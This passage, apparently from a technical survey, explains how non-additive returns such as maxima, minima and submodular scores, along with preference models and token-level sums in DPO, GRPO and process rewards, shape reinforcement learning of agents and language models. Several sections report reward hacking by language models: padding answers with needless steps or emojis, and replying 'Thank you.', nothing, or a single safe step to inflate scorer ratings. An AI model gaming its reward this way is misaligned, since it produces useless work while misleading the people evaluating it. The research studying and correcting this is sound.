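Ranking two options by their mean reward can give the opposite order once earlier rewards are included. Suppose an agent earns 0 and then chooses between a single reward of 5 and three rewards of 4. From the second state onwards, the single 5 has the higher mean, 5 against 4. Over the whole run, the three 4s have the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. The optimality equation that Tang and colleagues derive requires a policy that is best from every state, and no such policy exists here. Their learning algorithm returns a policy that maximises value from the current state onwards, so it would choose the 5.

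### The expected maximum

When outcomes are random, scoring by the maximum can also reverse the ranking of options. In an example from *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), an agent has received a reward of 6 and has one step left. One option gives 12 or 0 on a fair coin flip, and the other gives 9 or 7. There is no discounting.

The first option ends with a maximum of 12 or 6, which averages 9. The second ends with 9 or 7, which averages 8, so the first is better. But if the agent averages the last reward before taking the maximum, the first option scores max(6, 6) = 6 and the second scores max(6, 8) = 8, so it chooses the wrong one. Averaging first ignores that the agent keeps a maximum of at least 6 even if the coin lands badly. The result is never higher than the true expected maximum and is often lower. Sums avoid the problem because 6 plus the average of the last reward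 equals the average of 6 plus the last reward.

The first attempt at learning to maximise the highest reward, by Quah and Quek in 2006, mistakenly moved the average over later rewards inside the maximum. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) tried to correct this in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, but their derivation repeats the mistake. The error makes no difference when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, as in their test with gold mines on a grid. In that test, an agent that learned to maximise the sum collected 27.5 in total, and its best single reward was 6. The agent that learned to maximise the highest reward took a different route, reached a mine worth 9 and collected 26.8 in total.

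Veviurko and colleagues solve the problem by adding the highest reward so far, y, to the state. Without discounting, their equation is

v(s, y) = the average of v(s′, max(y, r)),

and v equals y when the run ends. The average is now taken over completed maximums. In the coin example y is 6 at the last step, and the values come out correctly at 9 and 8. If the agent had earned nothing before the last step, y would be 0, the values would be 6 and 8, and the second option would be right. For discounted rewards, they rescale y at each step and prove that the resulting update has the shrinking property.

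Like other repairs that enlarge the state, this one uses memory, but it stores only one extra number. The agent must still learn values for every combination of state and y. Even so, learning was often faster in their experiments. They had agents steer a ball through a maze in which cells closer to the goal gave higher rewards, and then spaced the rewarding cells further apart. As the gaps grew, agents that maximised the sum tended to settle in one of the intermediate cells. Agents that maximised the highest reward reached the goal at every spacing tried, because they gained nothing by staying in a cell whose reward they had already collected. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the agent's actions, their method still solved the maze, but the method of Gottipati and colleagues was highly inconsistent.

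Tang and colleagues discuss the same problem but do not fully solve it. They acknowledge that when the policy is random, their training algorithm maximises an aggregate of expected rewards, not the expected aggregate. They defend this as a meaningful goal, but the two can differ widely. If an agent opens ten boxes, only one of which, chosen at random, holds 10 coins, its best reward is always 10. But the expected reward from each box is 1, so the maximum of the expected rewards is also 1. They suggest learning the whole probability distribution of the aggregate instead, and leave this to future work.

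### Trying other returns on real tasks

In a small grid with a reward at the goal and penalties that varied from step to step, Tang and colleagues found that changing only the definition of the return changed the route the agent learned. The agent ignored the penalties along the way and took a short path when the return was the discounted maximum, but avoided the largest penalties when it was the minimum.

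The results with simulated machines are more mixed. A lunar lander that maximised the minimum reward descended cautiously, while one that maximised the discounted maximum fired its engines aggressively and risked hard landings. A lander that maximised the sum of rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the run ended, because any landing, good or bad, brings an unusually large reward or penalty. A one-legged robot that maximised the minimum reward stopped moving its joints and fell over, since its lowest rewards usually came from the penalty for moving. These rewards had been designed to be summed, and the experiments suggest that a designer who switches to another return will often have to redesign the rewards as well, although the method is meant to make that unnecessary.

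A single non-additive term can work better. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, kept the lander's usual sum and subtracted a multiple of its highest speed. This gave a consistently better trade-off between speed and the other goals than subtracting the squared speed at every step. Their method converts any return into a sum by making each reward the change in the return at that step. For the maximum, the rewards of run C become 6, 0 and 0, and those of run B stay at 0, 0 and 8. For the minimum, run C's become 6, −1 and −4, which add up to 1. The agent only has to remember the maximum or minimum so far to compute the next change.

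Both groups also tried the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment portfolio's average gain divided by the standard deviation of its gains. Earlier work had used an approximation that can be added up step by step. The agents divided money among 11 sectors of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. The researchers trained them on five years of data and tested them two years after the training period ended, repeating this for ten overlapping periods.

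| Source | Method | Sharpe ratio in test years |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | recursive Sharpe ratio | 1.12 ± 0.92 |
| Tang and colleagues | increments of the exact ratio | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Tang and colleagues | additive approximation | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| Nägele and colleagues | increments of the exact ratio | 0.51 ± 0.09 |
| Nägele and colleagues | additive approximation | 0.53 ± 0.26 |

The recursive method has the highest average, but the spread around each of the first three figures is large compared with the differences between them. Nägele and colleagues found a clear advantage for the exact ratio only in the training years, where it reached 13.33 against 10.51 for the approximation. They attributed the loss of this advantage in the test years to overfitting. It is also hard to attribute the recursive method's lead to a better objective, because undiscounted increments add up to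 exactly the same ratio. Tang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.9, and if they applied it to the increments too, these no longer added up to the ratio, which could explain part of the gap.

### Places that are worth less the second time

With a maximum, a second reward adds nothing unless it beats the first. Many goals have milder diminishing returns. A drone that surveys wildlife learns something from a second flight over nearly the same ground, but less than from the first. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose score F depends on the set of places they visit. F is submodular if

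F(A with v) − F(A) ≥ F(B with v) − F(B)

whenever B contains everything in A and v is in neither. In words, a place adds at least as much to a small set of visits as to a larger set that includes it. If the two sides are always equal, F is additive.

Suppose a drone flies along a row of squares and photographs the square below it and the one on each side. Over square 2, it photographs squares 1 to 3. Moving from there to square 3 adds only square 4, while moving to square 5 adds squares 4, 5 and 6. An additive reward for the number of squares in view gives 3 in every position, and another 3 for each extra step the drone hovers over square 2.

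Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone over a gorilla sanctuary and scored it for covering areas where nests are dense. With additive rewards, the drone got stuck over one dense area, and a racing car and a four-legged robot, both scored by the ground they covered, learned to stay where they were. The comparison is somewhat unfair to additive rewards, because the ones used here give each place the score it would have alone. Prajapat and colleagues concede that standard methods could train the car with other rewards.

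Submodular scores are much harder to maximise than additive ones. A standard problem with finitely many states and additive rewards can be solved exactly in polynomial time. Prajapat and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best submodular score, even when the outcome of every action is certain. The proof assumes that some problems in NP have no randomised algorithm with a running time only slightly above polynomial. It works by reduction from a problem already known to be hard to approximate, in which a path of limited length through a network must maximise a submodular function of the points it visits.

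The SubPO algorithm credits each action with the marginal gains that follow it. The marginal gain of a place is F after the visit minus F before it, so the drone earns 3 over square 2, then 1 for moving to square 3, and nothing for hovering. SubPO then makes actions more likely when the gains after them are high, as ordinary policy training does with rewards. The gains add up to F for the whole run minus its value at the start, so SubPO optimizes the right total even though each place's gain depends on the places visited before it.

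If each action leads almost surely to its own particular place, wherever the agent is, a variant of SubPO is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best score, and any point where plain gradient ascent stops reaches at least half. In general environments, the guarantee is 1 − c of the best score, where the curvature c is the largest proportion of its stand-alone value that a place can lose because of other visits. If every place always keeps at least half its value, for example, SubPO gets at least half the best score. But when a second visit to the same spot adds nothing, as in the coverage tasks, c is 1 and the guarantee is zero, so the good results on those tasks are purely empirical.

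SubPO does not always need the agent's history as an input. If the outcomes of actions are certain and the start is fixed, the policy itself determines the history, so a policy that uses only the current place and time can be optimal, though training may not find one. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, the version without history mostly explored one room, while the version that received the full history learned to explore both. In the gorilla sanctuary experiment, the two versions scored about the same, and the one without history needed less data.

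### The price in data and guarantees

Recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to pursue history-dependent goals. In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025) propose a method for submodular rewards that finds a provably approximate solution in feasible time. They report that it achieved higher rewards than the methods they compared it with.

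When a reward depends on the order of events, such as fetching a key before opening a door, a small automaton can track the relevant history. The usual approach treats each pair of environment state and automaton state as a new state, so the agent has to relearn how the environment works after picking up the key. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, learn the environment and the automaton separately. For example, with 100 environment states, 4 actions and 10 automaton states, an agent that needs 20 trials of each action in each state would need 80,000 trials under the usual approach. Learning the environment once would take 8,000, plus 1,000 observations of the automaton if its changes are deterministic. In their experiments, this reduced the number of trials by one to two orders of magnitude.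 They also prove that the agent acts nearly optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps. However, the agent must be able to observe the automaton's state, so someone has to know in advance which parts of the history matter.

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, drop that requirement. Their agent learns its own summary of the history, updating it from the previous summary, the last action and the newest observation. It learns the summary and the policy together to increase reward, and in five test environments this compared favourably with summaries trained to predict observations. The guarantee is weaker, because training approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, which need not be the best policy or close to it. The leading term of the bound grows as the length of a run to the power 3.5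 and falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so doubling the length takes about 128 times as many runs to keep the same bound.

Other researchers score a policy by how often it visits each state on average, using a function that need not be linear. One such score rewards the agent for spreading its visits evenly. This is easier to analyse than a score for each history, but it can miss what happens within a run. For example, an agent that flips a coin to choose one of two rooms and stays there for the whole run visits both equally often on average, but never sees both in the same run. To allow for the designer choosing the wrong function, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy against the worst function within a set distance of the chosen one. They tested the method on exploration and on safety training for a language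 model. Except in small problems with a known model of the environment, they too guarantee only that training approaches a point where small changes stop helping.

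## Reading a preference between two wholes as a difference of sums

When nobody can write down a reward, a developer can ask people to compare stretches of behaviour and work backwards from their answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for large neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network then learned a reward for every step such that

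P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards over each clip. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a sum in place of each score. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned eight tasks almost as well as they did from the true reward. Another 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips.

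### What a summing judge would be like

The formula describes a judge who gives each moment of a clip a separate value, adds up the values and ignores everything before and after the clip. Christiano and colleagues leave out discounting, and note that this treats the judge as indifferent to when things happen within the clip.

Clips of unequal length show how demanding the additivity assumption is. Suppose a robot walks steadily and every second of walking earns a reward of 1. The total reward for a ten-second clip is then 5 higher than for a five-second clip of the same walk, and the formula gives the longer clip a 99 per cent chance of being preferred. If every second earns −1 instead, the shorter clip has the 99 per cent chance. A judge who sums rewards and finds the two clips equally good must value each second of walking at exactly 0.

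When clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both sums by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the reward. That level doesn't matter if all runs are the same length, but it does if the agent can end a run. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Raising the reward to +1 per step makes it best never to reach the goal, yet both rewards fit equal-length comparisons equally well.

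Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by not letting runs vary in length. When a robot fell over, it received a penalty and the run continued. Comparing clips of different lengths could determine the level of the reward instead, but only if people judge a clip by adding up the value of its moments.

### How people judge sequences

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the other trial, which half the students did first, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then for 30 seconds more while it warmed to about 15°C. Most found the last 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Someone minimizing total pain would choose the shorter trial, because the longer one adds 30 seconds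 of pain to it.

The students' choices depended on how the longer trial ended. Of the 21 students whose reported discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

These choices fit a judge who averages the worst moment and the last one and largely ignores duration. Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though its sum is higher (19 versus 15). The average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 versus 8).

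Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. On average the students said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which is false. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after the first minute would have kept a hand in the water. If the choice was a mistake, the badness of pain may still be additive even though people's judgements of whole episodes are not. A reward model fitted to those judgements would give higher reward to an episode with extra pain if the ending was gentle. A developer who believes that the badness of an episode is the sum of the badness of its moments would do better to ask people about individual moments.

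Other violations are harder to explain by memory, because they appear in plans for the future. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 51 museum visitors to plan five Saturday dinners. When all the other dinners were at home, 88 per cent preferred a fancy French dinner on the third weekend to one on the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 49 per cent did. The lobster dinner is the same in both plans, so it cancels out of the difference between their sums, whatever weight each weekend has. At least 39 per cent of the visitors must have switched, apparently because they wanted to spread the good dinners out.

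People also like sequences that improve. Among 82 students who preferred French food to Greek, 80 per cent wanted a free French dinner in one month rather than in two. When they would also get a Greek dinner in the other month, 57 per cent wanted the French dinner last.

Loewenstein and Prelec fitted a model that adds two terms to the total value of a sequence. One measures how much better the remaining periods are than the past ones, and the other how unevenly the good outcomes are spread. They tested it on 52 people's ratings of 30 ways to arrange the same five weekends. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, against 0.38 for a discounted sum. The discounted sum reached 0.38 only with discount factors above 1 for most people, which gave later weekends more weight. When the factors were limited to at most 1, its correlation was 0.08.

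Judging dinners weeks apart or a minute in cold water is very different from judging a two-second clip of a robot. Those studies are a better guide to how people would judge long runs, where peaks, endings and spacing can matter more.

### Judging what happens after the clip

Even a judge who adds up rewards has a reason to consider what would happen after a clip ends. On Knox and colleagues' grid, the agent might approach the goal in one two-step clip and walk away from it in another. Most people would presumably prefer the first, but both clips have a reward sum of −2, so the formula predicts an even split.

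Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best available ones. Let V be the best total still obtainable from a situation. When outcomes are certain,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

Suppose the goal is five steps away, so V(start) is −5. A clip that moves two steps towards the goal has a V(end) of −3 and a regret of 0. A clip that moves two steps away has a V(end) of −7 and a regret of 4. If negative regret replaces the sum, the formula gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

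Regret is still a sum over steps, but each term now includes a forecast. Each action contributes the amount by which it lowers the best obtainable total, which is the negative of the action's advantage, and the values of the intermediate situations cancel. The regret model also fixes the level of the reward well enough to recover the best policies. Raising the reward per step from −1 to +1 changes which actions are best, and so changes the predicted answers even for clips of equal length.

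To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with rewards given in dollars. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had understood the game. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 57 per cent, against 54 per cent for the sum. The improvement is small, and neither model predicts individual answers well. But when the researchers held the difference between the sums fixed, people still tended to favour the clip with the greater rise in V, so they were using information that the sum leaves out. Both models led to near-optimal driving when given many comparisons, but the regret model did so more often when given few.

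Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare regret with the change in expected return, which is the rewards received plus V(end) minus V(start). If someone buys a lottery ticket that happens to win, the change in expected return gives credit for the win, but regret still counts the purchase as a bad decision. The researchers also tried to make people follow a chosen model. People followed it closely when they saw the relevant totals or after training. In a follow-up experiment in a new domain, training failed to make people follow one of the models, perhaps because the training was too tiring. Rewording the question had less consistent effects. How far people's judgements are additive thus depends partly on the instructions they receive.

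Interpreting approval as low regret also assumes that the judge knows how the environment works. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a judge wants an agent to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that an agent that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right. The judge therefore approves of a move to the left edge. An agent that knows the real layout and interprets the approval as low regret will conclude that the left edge itself is valuable.

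Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its sum of rewards plus the judge's estimate of the reward that will follow, which can be wrong. Fitting both parts separates the judge's goal from the judge's beliefs. They simulated two judges with the same goal but different beliefs about a grid of 25 squares, and recovered the same reward from both. Reaching an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons of short clips. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because the estimates of future reward then cancelled.

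*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a developer who fits the summed-reward formula to the preferences of people who judge by regret. The network then learns advantages, and the agent treats them as rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that within a single, correctly understood environment, advantages rank policies exactly as the original rewards do, but this guarantee does not extend to an agent that moves to a different environment.

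All these models assume that the person's underlying goal is a sum of rewards. They explain why someone might care about what follows a clip, but not why a lobster dinner in week five should change which week is best for a French dinner.

### Values that depend on the rest of the clip

Another approach lets the value of a moment vary with its context. *Preference Transformer* (2023) scores a clip as

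w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

In the formula in *PEARL* (2023), each reward r depends on the clip up to that step, and each weight w depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, so a longer clip doesn't score higher merely because it is longer. Such a model could learn to put most of the weight on the worst and last moments, and so predict people's choice of the longer cold-water trial.

In *Preference Transformer*, this model clearly outperformed earlier ones on navigation, locomotion and manipulation tasks, and its weights picked out events critical to people's decisions. But the paper leaves training the agent with these weights to future work. An agent that maximises the unweighted sum of the r's maximises a different total from the weighted sum that explained the judgements.

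*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) learns a reward with memory from labels for whole trajectories. Such a reward can represent a goal like fetching a key before opening a door. The agent then needs access to the same memory, as with the two doses of medicine.

### From clips to tokens

When annotators compare two finished answers from a language model, a reward model can give each answer a single score, with no sum over its parts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that the Bradley–Terry formula then assumes that each answer has a definite utility for its prompt and that the annotators' personal biases follow a logistic curve. They argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best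 of several answers, but training that maximises an average score also depends on the gaps between scores, just as the choice between gambles on heaters does.

A sum over tokens appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They start from the usual objective, expected score minus β times drift. Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of writing answer y to a given prompt. The model that maximises the objective writes y with probability

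p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(y) = β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β · log Z.

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. DPO therefore puts β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)) into the Bradley–Terry formula as an implicit score, and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the annotators' choices. The chain rule of probability, which makes drift a sum over tokens, does the same for the implicit score, with one term for each token:

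β · log(p(token) / p₀(token)).

This sum is exact whatever the annotators value, but the mathematics doesn't require treating each term as the worth of its token.

Suppose an answer consists of "grey" or "gray" followed by "colour" or "color". The original model picks each spelling at random, consistent answers score 1, mixed answers score 0, and β is 1. No fixed values for the words can reproduce these scores. The two consistent answers together use each word once, as do the two mixed ones, so fixed values would give both pairs the same total, but the consistent pair scores 2 and the mixed pair 0. Log-ratios between the best model's probabilities and the original's can reproduce the difference in scores. The best model also chooses the first word at random, so the first term is 0. It then raises the probability of a matching second word from 50 to 73 per cent, which gives a term of 0.38,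 and lowers that of a mismatch to 27 per cent, which gives −0.62. The totals for consistent and mixed answers therefore differ by exactly 1, as the scores do. This is possible because a word's term depends on the word before it, so "colour" gets 0.38 after "grey" and −0.62 after "gray".

The sum works because, for the best model, each term is the change in how well the answer can be expected to turn out, and the intermediate values cancel. Bowling and colleagues use increments that cancel in the same way to turn any utility over histories into rewards. The terms also depend on the original model. If that model was certain to write a particular token, the token's term is 0 however important the token is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the predominant method of preference training for language models follows from either the summed-reward or the regret model, so a developer can use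 it without reading the terms as rewards.

### Sums, averages and length

Developers can cut clips to the same length, but two answers seldom have the same number of tokens. The constant that cancelled for clips now matters, because adding it to every token's term changes the gap between two answers in proportion to the difference in their lengths. Take an answer of 10 tokens and one of 40:

| Term for each token | Score | 10 tokens | 40 tokens | Higher |
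|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (short), 0.1 (long) | sum | 3 | 4 | long |
| | average | 0.3 | 0.1 | short |
| | sum ÷ 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | long |
| −0.5 (short), −0.3 (long) | sum | −5 | −12 | short |
| | average | −0.5 | −0.3 | long |
| | sum ÷ 100 | −0.05 | −0.12 | short |

Summing tends to give long answers higher scores when the terms are positive and lower scores when they are negative. Dividing the sums by a constant keeps the order but weakens the preference. In the first case, the long answer's chance of being preferred falls from 73 per cent to just over 50. Averaging removes the direct effect of length, but padding can still raise the score if the extra tokens have above-average terms.

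Language models trained on preferences tend to write longer answers, and sums over tokens are not the only cause. Prasann Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback in their experiments. The reward models they studied gave each answer one score, so their bias toward length came from the comparisons and what the networks learned from them. Ryan Park and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO also exploits length, and they reduced the effect by penalizing length.

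In the same year, Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen proposed SimPO, which replaces DPO's implicit score with the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, times a constant. It also requires the preferred answer's score to exceed the other's by a set margin. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, without making answers much longer.

When trained on the sum of log-probabilities instead, the model wrote long, repetitive text, even though the sum favours short answers because log-probabilities are never positive. This happened because, whenever annotators had preferred the longer answer, training had to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to overcome that handicap.

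The same choice arises when a model learns from scores instead of comparisons. In GRPO, a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of answers to one question. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. The original formula applies an answer's result to each of its tokens, then averages over those tokens. If two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, both score 1 point below the average, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that this weaker penalty per token makes wrong answers grow longer during training. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

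Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every answer and stops dividing scores by their spread within the group. Here the chain rule does support a sum, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of the expected score therefore gives every token the answer's full weight, however long the answer is. In their experiments, the correction curbed the growth in length of wrong answers without reducing accuracy. However, long answers influence training more. With a constant of 1,000, the weights in the two wrong answers add up to −0.1 and −1.

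The Qwen team at Alibaba changed a different per-token quantity in GSPO, also in 2025. The answers used in training come from a slightly older version of the model, so each update has to correct for how much more or less likely the current version is to write them. GRPO corrects each token separately, whereas GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer because the score also applies to the whole answer. It takes the geometric mean over tokens to keep that ratio manageable. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, the full ratio is about 21,000, while the geometric mean is 1.01. The team reported more stable training, particularly for models that use only part of their network for each token. However, the geometric mean brings back the division by the answer's own length that Dr. GRPO removes.

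Developers who published their methods in 2025 made different choices. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. Mistral (for Magistral) and the Allen Institute for AI (for Olmo 3) divided by the total number of tokens in a group or batch of answers, which gives every token the same weight. The Allen Institute had already used a length-averaged version of DPO for its Tülu 3 models in 2024.

People can't easily compare whole runs of longer tasks, so the problem of judging clips returns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the summed-reward and regret models largely coincide when a language model makes a single decision, and they expect their work to be particularly useful for training over longer horizons. Recent methods for agents other than language models still rely on sums. *PAWS* (2026) learns an advantage for each step from preferences between clips of fixed length, then uses the clips'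 totals to update the policy. *SP3O* (2026) uses preferences to estimate the difference between two clips' returns directly, without a reward model.

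## Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it writes out its reasoning in steps, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. A process reward model is a network that scores each step separately, which can show where the reasoning went wrong. By early 2025, these scores had proved useful for picking the best of many finished answers, but attempts to train models on them had mostly disappointed. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed the poor training results to a mismatch between how developers ranked answers and how they trained models. They usually ranked each finished answer by its worst step, but in training they maximised the sum of the step scores.

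The validity of a proof is not a sum over its steps. If a proof contains two errors, correcting only one leaves it invalid, so validity fails the four-outcome test in the same way as the medicine that needs two doses.

Models had already learned to exploit the sum. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small language model for correct final answers and added the sum of its step scores, each at most 1, to the reward. The model wrote many needless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one such solution had a return of 146.42. After one pass through the training problems, the model's accuracy on a test of competition problems had fallen from 24.90 to 11.16 per cent, whereas training on final answers alone raised it from 24.90 to 30.58 per cent.

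### The minimum as a return

Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the scores of an answer's steps, and let step w have the lowest score. The return from step t onwards is

- r_w, if t is at or before w
- 0, if t comes after w.

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for it, because those steps led the model there. Standard training software adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues keep the addition and transform the scores first:

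rᵢ* = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)).

The fraction is a weight, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. Lower scores get more weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, the weight of the lowest-scoring step approaches 1, and the sum of the transformed scores approaches the lowest score. This weighting is called a softmin.

Suppose an answer has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, and the model then pads it with two empty "thinking" steps that score 0.9 each:

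| Rule | Three steps | With two empty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Softmin, T = 1 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Softmin, T = 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Padding raises the sum and the average but leaves the minimum unchanged. It also raises the softmin at a temperature of 1, so the softmin has to approximate the minimum fairly closely. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. When they varied it on one model, average accuracy was 45.6 per cent at 0.1 and 42.8 per cent at both 0.01 and 1.

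The sum and the minimum also assign credit differently within an answer. Under the sum, the returns from the three original steps are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. If the empty steps follow the error in the third step, the return from that step rises to 1.3, so training may encourage the error. Under the minimum, the return stays at −0.5.

Cheng and colleagues show the effect on a model's real answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The model wrote three steps of planning and six of calculation, some of them wrong. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, which teaches a model to plan without solving anything. Taking the minimum made all nine steps less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

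### Training with each rule

The main experiments used three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and about 8,000 competition problems. Cheng and colleagues trained the step scorer on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. They compared training on step scores alone, training on verified final answers alone, and a mixture in which only a tenth of the problems had verified answers. The table gives the reported accuracy, averaged over five mathematics tests, with the minimum as the rule for step scores:

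| Model | Before training | Verified answers | Step scores | Step scores and a tenth verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not some problems had verified answers. By step 80 the average was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on verified answers in about 30 per cent as many steps.

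The collapse is strong evidence against summing these particular scores, but the finer comparisons are less certain. The five test results behind the reported average of 49.3 actually average 48.3, which is no better than training on verified answers. The mixture's lead over step scores alone comes almost entirely from one short test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 against 60.0. On the other four tests, the gap averages 0.6 points. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline.

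The choice of models is another reason for caution. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding by Shao and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when their rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models do not. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the rewards are good. This objection applies less to the comparison between sum and minimum, because training under both rules started from the same model.

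### The reward for stopping early

Using the minimum step score did not end reward hacking. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the scores eventually rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply, at training step 270 in the run they plot. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you." or with nothing. They attribute this to the scorer, which processes text from left to right and so scores a harmless opening without information about whether a solution follows.

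Taking the minimum arguably makes this worse. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model that has written one safe step does best to stop there. Summing has the opposite fault, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

Two other failures had different causes, so neither is evidence for or against the minimum. In one, the model wrote its whole solution as a single very long step, because training compares each answer with the others in its group and an early version of that comparison penalized answers with more steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by comparing over tokens instead. In the other, training collapsed within five updates after long, repetitive answers began to pass the check on final answers.

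*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a rerun of PURE's code with three random seeds and new step scorers. With a scorer trained in the ordinary way on PRM800K, training with the minimum form collapsed in under 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This happened even with verified answers for a tenth of the problems, which Cheng and colleagues had recommended as a remedy. The trained models wrote empty or almost empty answers, which the scorer rated at about 0.65.

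A second scorer, trained without any human labels for steps, gave much better results. Both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training on its scores alone with no sign of hacking. However, Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit it after about 100 iterations by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, the model split the problem into its two cases, solved neither and scored 0.99. So how stable training with the minimum is depends heavily on the scorer.

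### Sums that padding cannot raise

Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum step score with a sum of raw scores, but a sum can also avoid rewarding padding. A language model decides how many steps to write, so it can raise the sum by adding acceptable steps if they score above 0, but not if they score 0 and bad steps score below 0.

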